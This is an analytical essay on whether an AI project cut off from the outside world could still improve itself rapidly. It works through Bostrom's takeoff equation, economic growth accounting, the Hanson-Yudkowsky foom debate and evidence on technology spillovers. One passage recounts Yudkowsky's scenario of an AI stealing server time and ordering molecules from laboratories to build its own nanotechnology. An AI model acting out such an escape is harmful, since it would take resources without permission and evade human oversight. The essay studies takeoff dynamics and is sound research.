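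The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses when credit can be divided among causes in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). He contrasts genes and environment with two forces that act on one particle, such as gravity and an electrical force. A physicist can work out the acceleration that each force would produce alone, and the two add up (as vectors) to the particle's actual acceleration, so it makes sense to ask how much each force contributed. A plant with no genes or no environment has no height, so genes and environment have no separate effects on height to add. Sober distinguishes how much each cause contributed from which cause makes more difference. The second question can have an answer even when we can't divide the outcome between the causes.

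The AI and the outsiders fall between Sober's two cases. Each can produce something alone, as a force can, but what they produce separately doesn't add up to what they produce together. The endowment is more like the plant's genes, since it produces nothing alone but is needed for anything to happen.

Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, writes that several of Lewontin's correct observations were still under-appreciated three decades later. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, is more critical, objecting that Lewontin's examples blur the line between effects and the measurable factors behind them, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. The category "outsiders" has the same problem. If we learn that removing outsiders lowers the project's output by 8 units, we still don't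 know whether the project needed their chips, their research papers or their advice.

### Solow's precedent

Economists also leave the initial stock out of some of their accounts. In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), the economist Robert Solow asked how much of the growth in American output came from extra capital, such as machines and buildings, and how much from better technology. A simple version of his method is:

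growth in output = technical change + (capital's share × growth in capital) + (labour's share × growth in labour)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. Suppose capital's share is 30%, and a country has 10% more machines than last year, the same number of workers and 5% more output. The extra machines account for 30% of 10%, or 3 percentage points of the growth in output. The remaining 2 points are the residual, which Solow attributed to technical change in a broad sense. He found that output per hour of work in the United States roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that the residual accounted for about seven-eighths of the increase.

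In Solow's account, a factory that was already standing in 1909 gets no credit for growth unless somebody enlarges it. Such factories produced much of the output in 1909, but Solow was explaining a change, and a stock that stays the same doesn't explain a change. Bostrom can defend leaving out a project's endowment on similar grounds, since his equation also explains a change.

The precedent doesn't extend to everything in Bostrom's sum. Solow leaves out all inputs that don't change, so labour adds nothing to growth in his account if a country's workforce stays constant. Bostrom leaves out only inputs that aren't current effort. Forty engineers who work steadily on an AI count in full towards O_project, because each month's research raises the system's level again.

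Outside knowledge is also a problem for both. *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, a historical essay, explains that Solow's growth model took the rate of technical progress as given from outside the model, though Solow recognised that the economy itself might generate it. An isolated project would have to generate all its new technology itself.

Solow's method avoids the double counting in the AI example because it deals with small changes. Suppose the AI works at a fraction a of its present effort, the outsiders work at a fraction b of theirs, and monthly progress is 2a + 4b + 4ab. This formula matches all four figures in the example. A 1% cut in the AI's effort lowers progress by 0.06 units, and a 1% cut in the outsiders' effort lowers it by 0.08. Cutting both by 1% lowers it by 0.1396, almost exactly the sum, because the overlap between two small cuts is tiny.

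But if we multiply the small losses by a hundred to get each party's total contribution, we get 6 and 8 again. Solow's shares sum to 100% because he assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. In the AI example, doubling both a and b would raise progress from 10 to 28. An economist could use this method to estimate the effect of a slightly smaller chip budget, but it wouldn't give fixed shares of the whole, and it would be a poor guide to what happens when a project loses all outside help.

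### Statements that don't depend on a convention

If the outsiders stopped work, monthly progress would fall from 10 units to 2. This holds whether or not we list the endowment as a party, and whichever rule we use to divide the credit. But we have to specify what stays in place (here, the whole endowment) and how long the interruption lasts. Progress might be 2 units in the first month and less a year later, as computers break down and nobody replaces them. It might also recover if the AI learned to do some of the outsiders' work, or if more computing power could substitute for researchers.

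We should also consider inputs in combination. If a project has two chip suppliers and either could provide all the chips it needs, losing one would have no effect, but losing both could stop the project. Someone who considered the loss of each supplier separately would wrongly conclude that the project didn't need chips.

Some comparisons also remain valid. With two parties, removing the one that can do more alone always causes the larger loss, because the loss from removing either party is the total minus what the other can do alone. The party that can do more alone also gets the larger Shapley share. We can therefore restate Bostrom's crossover without dividing credit, as the point where the AI alone would improve itself faster than everyone else could improve it without its help, given the same endowment. In the example, the AI manages 2 units alone and everyone else manages 4, so it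 has not reached the crossover.

This works only if we treat the project and the world as one party, as the restated question does. Suppose the AI, the project and the world are all indispensable and together produce a value of 10. If we count them as three parties, each gets a Shapley share of about 3.3, so the AI gets half as much as the other two combined. If we merge the project and the world before calculating, the AI gets 5 and they get 5 between them.

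If we agree on a start date and leave out the endowment, a fully isolated project's O_world is zero under any rule that gives nothing to a party that contributes nothing. By contrast, "the AI is responsible for 40% of its own improvement" has no definite meaning until we know the start date, the parties and the rule for sharing what they produce together. A company can also count how much of its code an AI writes, but this only measures who did a particular task. An AI could write 90% of the code while engineers decided what was worth writing, and the count would not measure how much slower the work would be without the AI or without the engineers.

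## How does cutting off the outside world change the speed of improvement?

Losing outside help immediately slows an AI's improvement because it reduces the optimization power O in Bostrom's equation, dI/dt = O/R. The long-run effect depends on how the recalcitrance R changes as the system improves and on how capable the system already is when the help stops.

### Constant recalcitrance

Suppose everyone except the system, meaning the project's staff and the rest of the world together, supplies a steady amount of effort c. As in Bostrom's simplest illustration, O_system equals I. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then:

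dI/dt = (I + c) / k

Bostrom solves this only for c = 0, but the general solution is just as short. Because c doesn't change, I + c rises exactly as fast as I does, so it grows exponentially from its starting value:

I + c = (I₀ + c)·e^(t/k)

A second system that gets no help but starts at I₀ + c instead of I₀ would be at level (I₀ + c)·e^(t/k) at time t, which is always exactly c above the helped system's level. This gap soon becomes trivial compared with the levels, which keep growing. In the long run, a permanent outside flow of c therefore has the same effect as a one-off addition of c to the starting level, because early help compounds and later help is small compared with what the system does for itself.

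With k = 12 months, a starting level of 1 and outside effort of 4, the helped system reaches 738 after five years, while one isolated from the start reaches 148. By then both double about every 8.3 months, and the isolated system stays about 19 months behind (12 × ln 5). If it had been cut off only after reaching level 40, it would have been permanently delayed by about five weeks.

Benthall's version, O = αI + β, allows for a system that puts only a share α of its intelligence into improving itself. The same steps then show that an outside flow of β is worth a one-off addition of β/α to the system's intelligence. If α is 0.1 instead of 1, outside help is worth ten times as much and the system's own growth is ten times slower, so a system that is poor at improving itself loses the most from isolation.

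The delay stays fixed only if outside effort is steady, and Bostrom expects outside effort to grow. Suppose k is 48 months, so that the system alone would double every 33 months, while outside effort doubles every 24 months. The connected system eventually doubles every 24 months too and supplies 72% of the total effort. (The share is 1/(kg), where g is the growth rate of outside effort.) Although this system is well past the crossover, isolation would lengthen its doubling time from 24 months to 33, and it would fall further behind a connected system every year.

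### Falling recalcitrance

In his box on the mathematics of the takeoff, Bostrom also considers a case in which improvement gets easier. He supposes that a steady outside effort c doubles the system's capability every 18 months before the system contributes much itself. Constant effort produces a constant doubling time only if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability, so R = 1/I. This gives dI/dt = cI, with c = ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385 per month.

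The system reaches the crossover, where its own effort matches everyone else's, when I = c. From then on:

dI/dt = (I + c)·I

Intelligence now enters twice, since a more capable system both supplies more effort and gets more from each unit of effort. The time from the crossover to any later level I is:

t = (1/c)·ln(2I / (I + c))

The next doubling, to I = 2c, takes ln(4/3)/c, which is the 7.5 months that Bostrom reports. As I rises without limit, the fraction inside the logarithm approaches 2 and t approaches ln 2 / c, so growth becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom puts the thousandfold gain at 17.9 months, but the formula gives 17.97, about two days later. The system nearly quadruples in those two days, from about 260 times its starting level to 1,000 times. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration and expects physical limits to end such growth before it becomes infinite.

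He doesn't consider what happens if the help stops, but his equation gives an answer. If outside effort changes to p when the system is at level I, the time left before growth becomes infinite is:

T = ln(1 + p/I) / p

At the crossover this is ln(1 + p/c)/p, which tends to 1/I as p approaches zero. The table gives the formula's values at the crossover and at an eighth of that level, three doublings earlier.

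| Level when the help changes | Outside effort afterwards | System's share of effort just afterwards | Months until infinite growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (the crossover) | c (no change) | 50% | 18 |
| c | c/2 | 67% | 21 |
| c | 0 | 100% | 26 |
| c/8 | c (no change) | 11% | 57 |
| c/8 | c/2 | 20% | 84 |
| c/8 | 0 | 100% | 208 |

If the staff and the world had been contributing equally, the c/2 rows describe a project that loses the world but keeps its staff. The zero rows describe the extreme case where the staff stop working too. Losing half the outside effort delays the project by three months if it happens at the crossover, but by 27 months if it happens three doublings earlier. Losing all of it causes a delay of eight months at the crossover and more than twelve years at the earlier level, because the weaker system can't yet replace the lost effort.

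All these figures assume recalcitrance keeps falling after the project is cut off, which is doubtful. Bostrom bases the 18-month doubling on Moore's law for computer hardware combined with advances in software. In note 23 he concedes that the semiconductor industry's investment and staff grew over that period, so Moore's law alone overstates the progress from a constant effort. He thinks adding software may make 18 months plausible again. But much of that progress came from chip makers and university researchers, and a sealed project would no longer receive their results.

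Suppose that isolation at the crossover freezes recalcitrance at its current value, while the staff keep supplying c/2. Growth is now only exponential, and a thousandfold gain takes 169 months, or about 14 years. If we restored the world's effort but left recalcitrance frozen, it would still take 161 months. In this case, losing the world's effort adds eight months and freezing recalcitrance adds nearly twelve years, so looking only at O_world would miss most of the delay.

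### The crossover paradox

Isolation also makes the crossover easier to reach. With O_world gone, the system need only outdo the project's staff.

In the falling-recalcitrance model, a connected system reaches crossover at capability level c, where it contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else combined. If the staff supply c/2 and the outside world is cut off, the system reaches crossover at c/2. A connected system at c/2 supplies only a third of the total effort, so it has not reached crossover, but it is improving one and a half times as fast as the isolated one.

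Isolation can even make the crossover come earlier. Suppose recalcitrance is constant at 12 months, the system starts at level 1, the staff supply 2 units of effort and the world supplies 8. The connected system crosses at level 10 after 7.2 months. The isolated system crosses at level 2 after 3.5 months, when the connected one would be at level 4.7. If recalcitrance falls, isolation can make the crossover earlier or later. For example, if the system starts at c/8 and the staff supply c/2, the isolated system crosses after 48 months and the connected one after 39.

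A high internal share therefore does not indicate fast improvement. In the table's c/8 rows, the system that supplies 11% of the effort finishes first, and the one that supplies 100% finishes last. Bostrom associates the crossover with faster growth because he is thinking of a system that reaches it by becoming more capable. A system can also reach it because everyone else does less, for example if the project sends its engineers home, and then growth slows down.

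### Rising recalcitrance

Growth is only linear in Benthall's case where recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. His equation for it is:

dI/dt = (α₀I + β₀) / (α₁I + β₁)

The numerator adds the system's effort to everyone else's. In the denominator, α₁ is how steeply recalcitrance rises as the system improves, and β₁ is the part of recalcitrance that doesn't depend on intelligence. As I grows large, the two β terms become negligible and the rate approaches α₀/α₁. Benthall describes the rate as rising toward this value, but if outsiders supply enough of the early effort, the rate starts above it and falls.

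Since β₀ drops out, outside effort has no effect on the final rate, but it does raise the level. Suppose that recalcitrance equals I, outside effort is 10 and the system starts at 10. After 100 units of time, a system with outside help is at 129 and an isolated one is at 110. After 1,000 units, they are at 1,050 and 1,010. The lead grows from 19 to 40 but falls from 18% of the isolated system's level to 4%.

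Benthall offers a reason to expect recalcitrance to rise. He treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence and models a predictor that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by Bayes's rule. The predictor could improve by calculating more accurately or faster, or by having better prior beliefs or better data. Accuracy can't get better than perfect, and speed can't exceed what the hardware allows. The prior is by definition what the system starts with before it has any evidence, so the system has no intelligent way to improve it. Only data has no such limit, but the system has to get data from its surroundings.

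If Benthall is right, a system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, which an isolated project would have to produce for itself. But the limit could still be far away. A program that runs at a thousandth of the speed its hardware allows could become up to a thousand times faster before reaching the limit on speed. Developers also try many designs and keep the ones that predict well, so in practice they use evidence to improve a system's built-in assumptions. Benthall says his argument isn't decisive.

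### When gains reproduce

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks a different question, which is whether a small gain in capability grows or fades from one development cycle to the next. He answers it with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for the infections that each case causes:

R_AI = χa / σ

He measures capability, x, by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of research tasks. The scale is logarithmic, so each halving of the cost adds the same amount to x. The recursive gain, a, is how much a rise in x would increase the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way. The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after losses in testing, training and deployment. The frontier hardening, σ, is how quickly research becomes less productive because the remaining improvements are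 harder to find.

If a is 3, a rise of 0.01 in x could make research 3% more productive. With χ at 0.5, the actual increase is only 1.5%. With σ at 2, the same rise in x also makes further progress 2% harder. R_AI is therefore 1.5/2 = 0.75, so successive gains shrink. If the laboratory raised χ to 0.8 by testing and adopting the AI's proposals more efficiently, R_AI would be 1.2 and successive gains would grow, even though the AI would be no more capable.

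In Burtsev's minimal model, the formula for R_AI doesn't include baseline speed. More researchers, money or computers multiply the feedback and the hardening equally, so they speed up progress without changing which is larger. Losing outside researchers could therefore halve a project's speed without changing R_AI. A project can also improve quickly with R_AI below 1, or slowly with R_AI above 1.

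The speed of improvement also depends on how long each improvement takes to feed back into research. If that takes half a year and R_AI is 1.1, the effect of a small gain takes at least 3.6 years to double, however fast the research is. An isolated project with short development cycles could therefore recover some of the speed it loses by being cut off.

Amplification may also be temporary. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R_AI starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 as closure improves, then falls below 1 again as research gets harder. This brief amplification, together with the weaker feedback before and after it, cuts the time to his threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level ability, from 24 years to 12.9. A new scientific idea could prolong the amplification by opening up more improvements, but an isolated project would have to find that idea itself.

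Burtsev chose his values for illustration and says existing evidence doesn't determine a, χ or σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a closely related threshold with outside inputs held fixed. It roughly estimates that a one-point gain in AI capability now raises research productivity by 9%, below the 15% needed.

We can put Bostrom's equation into the same form by taking x to be the logarithm of I. A 1% rise in I then raises total effort by 1% times the system's share. With constant recalcitrance, σ is 1, so R_AI equals that share. A system that supplies half the effort has an R_AI of 0.5. If all outside help disappears, R_AI rises to 1 while the growth rate halves, which is the crossover paradox again. The paradox doesn't arise in Burtsev's minimal model because the baseline there multiplies the AI's contribution, whereas Bostrom's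 equation adds outside effort to it.

### Two laboratories

So far we have assumed that outside effort doesn't depend on what the AI achieves. In practice, other laboratories may use a project's results and produce something the project can use in turn. Burtsev represents this with a table of reproduction numbers, one for each laboratory's effect on itself and one for its effect on each of the others. The table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which gains eventually multiply in each round, replaces R_AI.

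Suppose each of two laboratories has a feedback of 0.7 on itself and passes 0.4 to the other:

| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To B | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If we treat each development cycle as one step and both laboratories start with a gain of 1, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 after one cycle and 2.6 after ten. Together they amplify the gain, but alone each would multiply it by 0.7 per cycle and have less than 0.03 left after ten.

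This could be hard to see from inside one laboratory. If A starts with a gain of 1 and B with none, A has 0.7 and B has 0.4 after one cycle, and they have 0.65 and 0.56 after two. The total grows by 10% each cycle, but A doesn't get back above 1 until the eighth. If A judged the exchange by its own results over the first few cycles, it might conclude that its improvements were dying out and that sharing them was a waste.

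Two laboratories amplify each other's gains only if results pass in both directions. If both have the same internal feedback, the combined figure is that feedback plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. If B still passes 0.4 to A but A passes only 0.1 back, the figure is 0.7 + √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.9, and gains fade. If A passes nothing back, the figure is 0.7, the same as with no contact. A's secrecy would then have ended the amplification as completely as isolation would, even though A would still receive B's results and so wouldn't be isolated in Bostrom's sense.

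Isolation can't raise the reproduction number in this model, because removing a positive transfer never increases the largest eigenvalue. It also doesn't always prevent amplification, since a laboratory with an internal feedback of 1.2 would amplify its gains on its own. If that laboratory were connected to the 0.7 laboratory by transfers of 0.4 each way, the pair would have a reproduction number of about 1.42.

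Burtsev runs two simulations, each with three laboratories. In the closed one, the laboratories share little, and the leading one starts with an internal figure of exactly 1. The first laboratory reaches AGI after 10.4 years and artificial superintelligence, a much higher threshold, 6.1 years later. In the open one, the laboratories all start below 1 but share a great deal. The first reaches AGI after about 9.8 years and superintelligence only 2.8 years later, even though baseline research effort is 20% lower and the feedback delay is 0.5 years instead of 0.3. The result depends on how much transfer he assumed, and a fully isolated laboratory would lose even the limited sharing in his closed simulation.

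## Could a small isolated project outgrow the rest of the world?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about whether one small project could pull ahead of everybody else on its own. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, while Yudkowsky expects something like it once an AI can redesign itself. They argued mostly in blog posts in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

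Yudkowsky and Hanson called this event "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of it as "a fast, local increase in capability". Fast means weeks or hours, and the resulting AI is far smarter than anything else around. A local project need not be isolated. Isolation would remove its outside inputs, so most reasons to doubt that a small connected project could outgrow the world apply even more strongly to an isolated one.

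A project that starts with a hundred-thousandth of the world's research capacity would need about 17 more doublings than the world makes in the same period to catch up. If it doubled every year while the world doubled every 15 years, this would take about 18 years. To catch up within a year, it would have to double about every 22 days. A project that started a tenth as large would need only three or four additional doublings, so starting size matters less than whether the project can keep growing that much faster than the rest of the world.

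### UberTool

Hanson starts with tools that people use to improve other tools. Better lathes help to make better measuring instruments, for example, and better instruments help to make better lathes. Suppose a 1% improvement in the lathes leads to a 0.8% improvement in the instruments, and a 1% improvement in the instruments leads to a 0.5% improvement in the lathes. The original 1% leads to a further 0.4% improvement in the lathes, then another 0.16%, and so on, for a total of about 1.7%. The improvement would keep going only if the two effects, here 0.8 and 0.5, multiplied to at least 1. Hanson thinks bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that only three in human history changed the growth rate of the world economy substantially and for long.

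Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool that asks a venture capitalist for money. It plans to spend millions on a set of tools that improve each other. It might sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own developers until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan wouldn't act that way.

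The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and then led a skilled team that built many of them. In 1968 the team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The team never came close to displacing anyone, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

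One team that ran out of money is weak evidence about what a well-funded team could do, so Hanson's explanation matters more than the example. He doubts that Engelbart would have done much better if he could have seen modern software, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones. The small insights usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools. If Hanson is right, a sealed project could have the world's best basic design and still lack most of the small insights needed to make it work.

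Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap is larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is smaller if competitors buy inputs from each other, since a winner's suppliers gain too. It is also smaller if competitors can find out what the winner did and copy it. He thinks one early form of life eliminated all the others, whereas farming and industry spread their benefits more evenly, mainly because information leaked more easily.

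### What a local explosion would require

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* sets out the conditions for a local explosion; the passage is reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). A small team with tiny resources would have to find a powerful innovation in the overall design of AI systems, quickly find several related ones with the AI's help, and keep them all secret. The AI would then have to become better than the rest of the world combined at innovation, theft or some mixture of the two, even though everyone else is also innovating, has AIs and guards against theft. All this would have to happen within days to months.

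An isolated project can't use theft, so it would have to win by innovation alone.

Hanson gives 15 reasons to doubt the scenario. Several concern architecture, which he says made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research. He compares brains to cities and economies, in which a mass of useful detail matters more than the overall plan. Other reasons concern research. He thinks that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress, and that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research. The list is very compressed, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites are much less conclusive than his wording suggests.

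The transformer, a new architecture that appeared a year after Hanson's book, mattered a great deal, which counts against his claim about AI research. But Google published it and its competitors adopted it, as he would have expected.

### An AI that rewrites its own design

Yudkowsky thinks economic history is a poor guide because whatever produced the improvements stayed nearly the same throughout. The animals that natural selection produced, such as cats and butterflies, did not redesign it. People invented science and industry with brains much like those of the first farmers. Each discovery made further discoveries easier, but the brain remained what he calls a protected level, a part that the process of improvement uses but cannot rewrite. He allows a few partial exceptions, such as sexual reproduction and writing, and thinks progress became permanently faster after each.

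An AI that understood its own code would have no such protected level. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a wheelbarrow whose speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered. The distance grows exponentially, as intelligence does in Bostrom's simplest illustration. Yudkowsky expects a self-rewriting AI to make no progress if it is too weak to improve itself, and to take off if it is above a threshold.

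Hanson replied that this depends on what counts as a change to the improver rather than to its products. Economists already study which innovations raise growth rates, and he wanted to know how Yudkowsky's distinction differed from theirs. He also saw no reason why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

An AI project could plausibly speed itself up far more than Engelbart's team did, because AI could do a larger share of the work. Yudkowsky himself attributes Engelbart's failure partly to weak "recursivity", by which he means how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. If Engelbart's tools handled 10% of his team's work, then even infinitely fast tools would have made the team only 11% more productive, because people still had to do the other 90%. An AI that could do all of the work would have no such ceiling. But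 an AI that did 90% of the work infinitely fast would make a project only ten times as productive, so the work it could not do would soon determine the project's speed.

Yudkowsky restated the dispute in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) with a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that result from one neutron through the fissions it causes. Above 1, the reaction grows. For AI, k loosely resembles Burtsev's reproduction number, since it determines whether gains grow or fade. He describes three positions:

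| Value of k | Argument | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Each further gain needs exponentially more computing | Self-improvement dies out |
| Slightly above 1 | AI joins a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny part | Growth speeds up gradually across the world |
| Well above 1, with quick feedback | AI can improve its own hardware and basic algorithms, as people never could | One AI rapidly overtakes everyone |

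He attributes the middle position roughly to Hanson, but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson predicts that within a few centuries the economy will probably start doubling every few months or faster, after a transition of about a decade. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the growth happens in one project or across the whole economy.

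The first reactor also shows why the speed of feedback matters. In December 1942 its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of them emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and without these late neutrons k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could similarly grow through fast improvements, such as rewriting its software or moving to more computers, without waiting for a new chip factory.

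However, the AI in his scenario relies on the outside world. It buys or steals time on other people's servers. Later it emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which send back the finished molecules within 72 hours, and it uses the molecules to start building its own nanotechnology. In a sealed facility, it could only rewrite its software and make better use of the machines already there.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that k could be large is human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to produce. He calls this summary incredibly oversimplified. The evidence also comes from selection acting on whole populations over millions of years, so it may not tell us how hard an engineer would find the next improvement. Hanson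 instead thinks that humans surpassed other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that a small difference in brains could have been enough to make sharing possible.

### Does civilisation do the improving?

The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He thinks that most human intelligence lies outside people's heads, in language, books, tools and institutions. An individual brain can't make itself much smarter, and no person working alone has designed an intelligence greater than their own. Civilisation improves itself, but over many generations. Chollet adds that scientific progress has been roughly linear even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially.

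Yudkowsky answered in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He accepts that people build on culture but thinks the quality of the brain still matters. He had pointed out in 2008 that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment wouldn't help them much. The reply also cites AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human players at Go without studying their games, as a system that did not need the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation.

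An isolated project starts with much of what Chollet calls civilisation, so his argument doesn't show that intelligence depends on continuing contact with the outside world. His argument is a bigger problem for the project if progress also needs millions of people who try things, disagree and notice each other's mistakes. The project could try to replace these people with many copies of its AI, but copies with the same training may make the same mistakes.

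### More effort than before, or more than the world?

Bostrom expects the effort on a promising AI to increase. Katja Grace objects in *Superintelligence 6* that an increase would still leave the project far from rivalling the world as a source of useful inputs. She regards the extra hardware and written material that might help the project as one-off gains, and she asks for numbers. Bostrom's argument needs either an unusually large rise in optimisation power or an unusually close crossover, and she finds nothing in his chapter to show that AI differs from other technologies in either way. She considers his case insufficient but doesn't claim that his conclusion is false.

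A small model in the same notes shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. It compares a project that supplies all its own inputs with one that the world helps. Both start at a tenth of the world's size and initially grow at the same pace, but the self-sufficient project reaches rapid growth much sooner. The helped project starts with inputs of 1.1, made up of 0.1 from itself and 1 from the world, while the self-sufficient project has only its own 0.1. To match the helped project's initial growth, the self-sufficient project has to get 11 times as much improvement from each unit of input. Hanson doubts that any small project could have such an advantage.

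Isolation makes the crossover easier to reach, but it doesn't make it easier to outgrow the rest of the world. To do that, a sealed AI would have to improve faster than all the AI projects outside, which still have new chips, new recruits and each other's results.

### A small team with a new kind of AI

A project could also do without the world's effort if improvement were very easy. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent and that a different, more brain-like kind of AI will. He thinks getting from this new AI's first impressive results to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, describes a similar advance that takes millions of person-years. Byrnes also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level AI.

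In Bostrom's equation, this means recalcitrance is so low that a fast takeoff needs neither a large increase in optimisation power nor an AI that improves itself. Fifteen engineers could supply 30 person-years of work in two years, the longest Byrnes expects the final stretch to take. Isolation would make little difference in that time.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex, its outer layer, as a fairly uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units, which a small genome can specify. People invented farming, science and computers with this one design. Hanson thinks a large community has to work out the mass of useful detail, while Byrnes expects the AI to learn most of it for itself. An isolated AI would have to learn it from stored material and from whatever it could try inside the facility.

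The brain proves that a very capable learner can exist, but not that engineers could complete one in 30 person-years, a figure Byrnes offers as a guess. People with essentially modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, which suggests that a good learning system may improve its situation slowly until it has accumulated knowledge to build on. An AI with a library would have that knowledge from the start, so the comparison is better evidence that an isolated project needs a stock of knowledge at the start than that it needs continuing help.

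Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, since somebody has usually found the idea already. But he notes that people sometimes miss simple ideas for decades, such as putting wheels on suitcases. A related objection is that early versions of the new AI would be useful enough to attract competitors before the final version arrived. He thinks this kind of AI will do little of note until it is nearly superintelligent, and he can't identify anything that would delay it for long between those two stages.

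Even the small team Byrnes imagines would rely heavily on other people's work. He expects researchers who publish their papers and code openly to make the discoveries that lead to the new design, and he thinks the final work could draw on 100,000 papers about the brain. A team that isolated itself before the crucial ideas appeared would have to find them itself. He also estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once the method was known, so the first team would have to keep the method secret or move very quickly. He estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance disagree with his starting point and think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

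### Countries and companies

Economic research on countries gives some idea of how much human groups ordinarily gain from each other. In *International Technology Diffusion* (2004), a review of this research, Wolfgang Keller reports that foreign sources of technology account for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries. If a country's productivity grows by 2% a year and 90% of that comes from abroad, its own research accounts for 0.2 percentage points. At 0.2% a year, productivity would take nearly 350 years to double instead of 35.

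This calculation probably exaggerates the harm from isolation, because a country that lost access to foreign technology would redirect some of its effort to replacing it. The 90% figure also describes most countries, while a few rich countries do most of the world's research, so a leading AI project is better compared to a leading country. In a 1999 paper with the same title as Keller's, Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum studied five of the largest research economies and estimated that the United States and Japan together drove at least two-thirds of growth in each. Leading countries evidently depend less on others, but these were whole nations with huge numbers of researchers.

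Companies benefit from each other's work too. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen followed several hundred American companies from 1981 to 2001. A competitor's research can help a company by giving it ideas, or hurt it by taking its customers. To separate these effects, the study used patents to find companies that worked on similar technology and sales figures to find those that sold in the same markets. Similar companies might also increase research together because their field had become promising, so the study used changes in tax incentives to isolate the effect of the research. It estimated the return on research at about 55% for society and 21% for the company that paid for it.

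The gap supports Hanson's view that useful knowledge leaks. But these companies held patents, which disclose how an invention works, while UberTool planned to keep its main improvements secret. The averages also don't show what happens to a company that receives nothing.

Leaks also matter less if the leader improves very quickly. Suppose rivals always have what the leader had three months ago. A leader that doubles its capability every year is then only 19% ahead, while one that doubles every 22 days is about 18 times as capable. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Copying kept companies roughly level in the 1980s, but it might therefore fail to do the same for AI projects. However, an isolated project would first have to reach that rate of growth, and the spillover evidence suggests that isolation would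 make this harder.

### Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had a population of perhaps 4,000 and an unusually simple set of tools. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older layers but not in later ones. Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) argues that the Tasmanians lost the skills of making bone tools and fishing because too few people remained in contact to maintain them.

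In his model, everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most fall short, but a few happen to do better than their teacher, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is about:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary and N is the number of learners. A larger group is more likely to include someone who does exceptionally well. If α is 9 times β, for example, the group needs about 4,550 learners to maintain the skill. With 4,000 it slowly loses the skill, and with 100,000 it improves by about 3β per generation.

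The philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed this kind of explanation in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). They argued that the models rest on doubtful assumptions about how people learn, and that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't consistently show that larger populations have more complex technology. Learners can copy the best person on an island only if they can identify and reach that person, and in small societies they may learn mainly from their parents. The Tasmanians might also have given up some tools because these were no longer worth making. Tasmania is a single case, so we can't determine from it which explanation is right.

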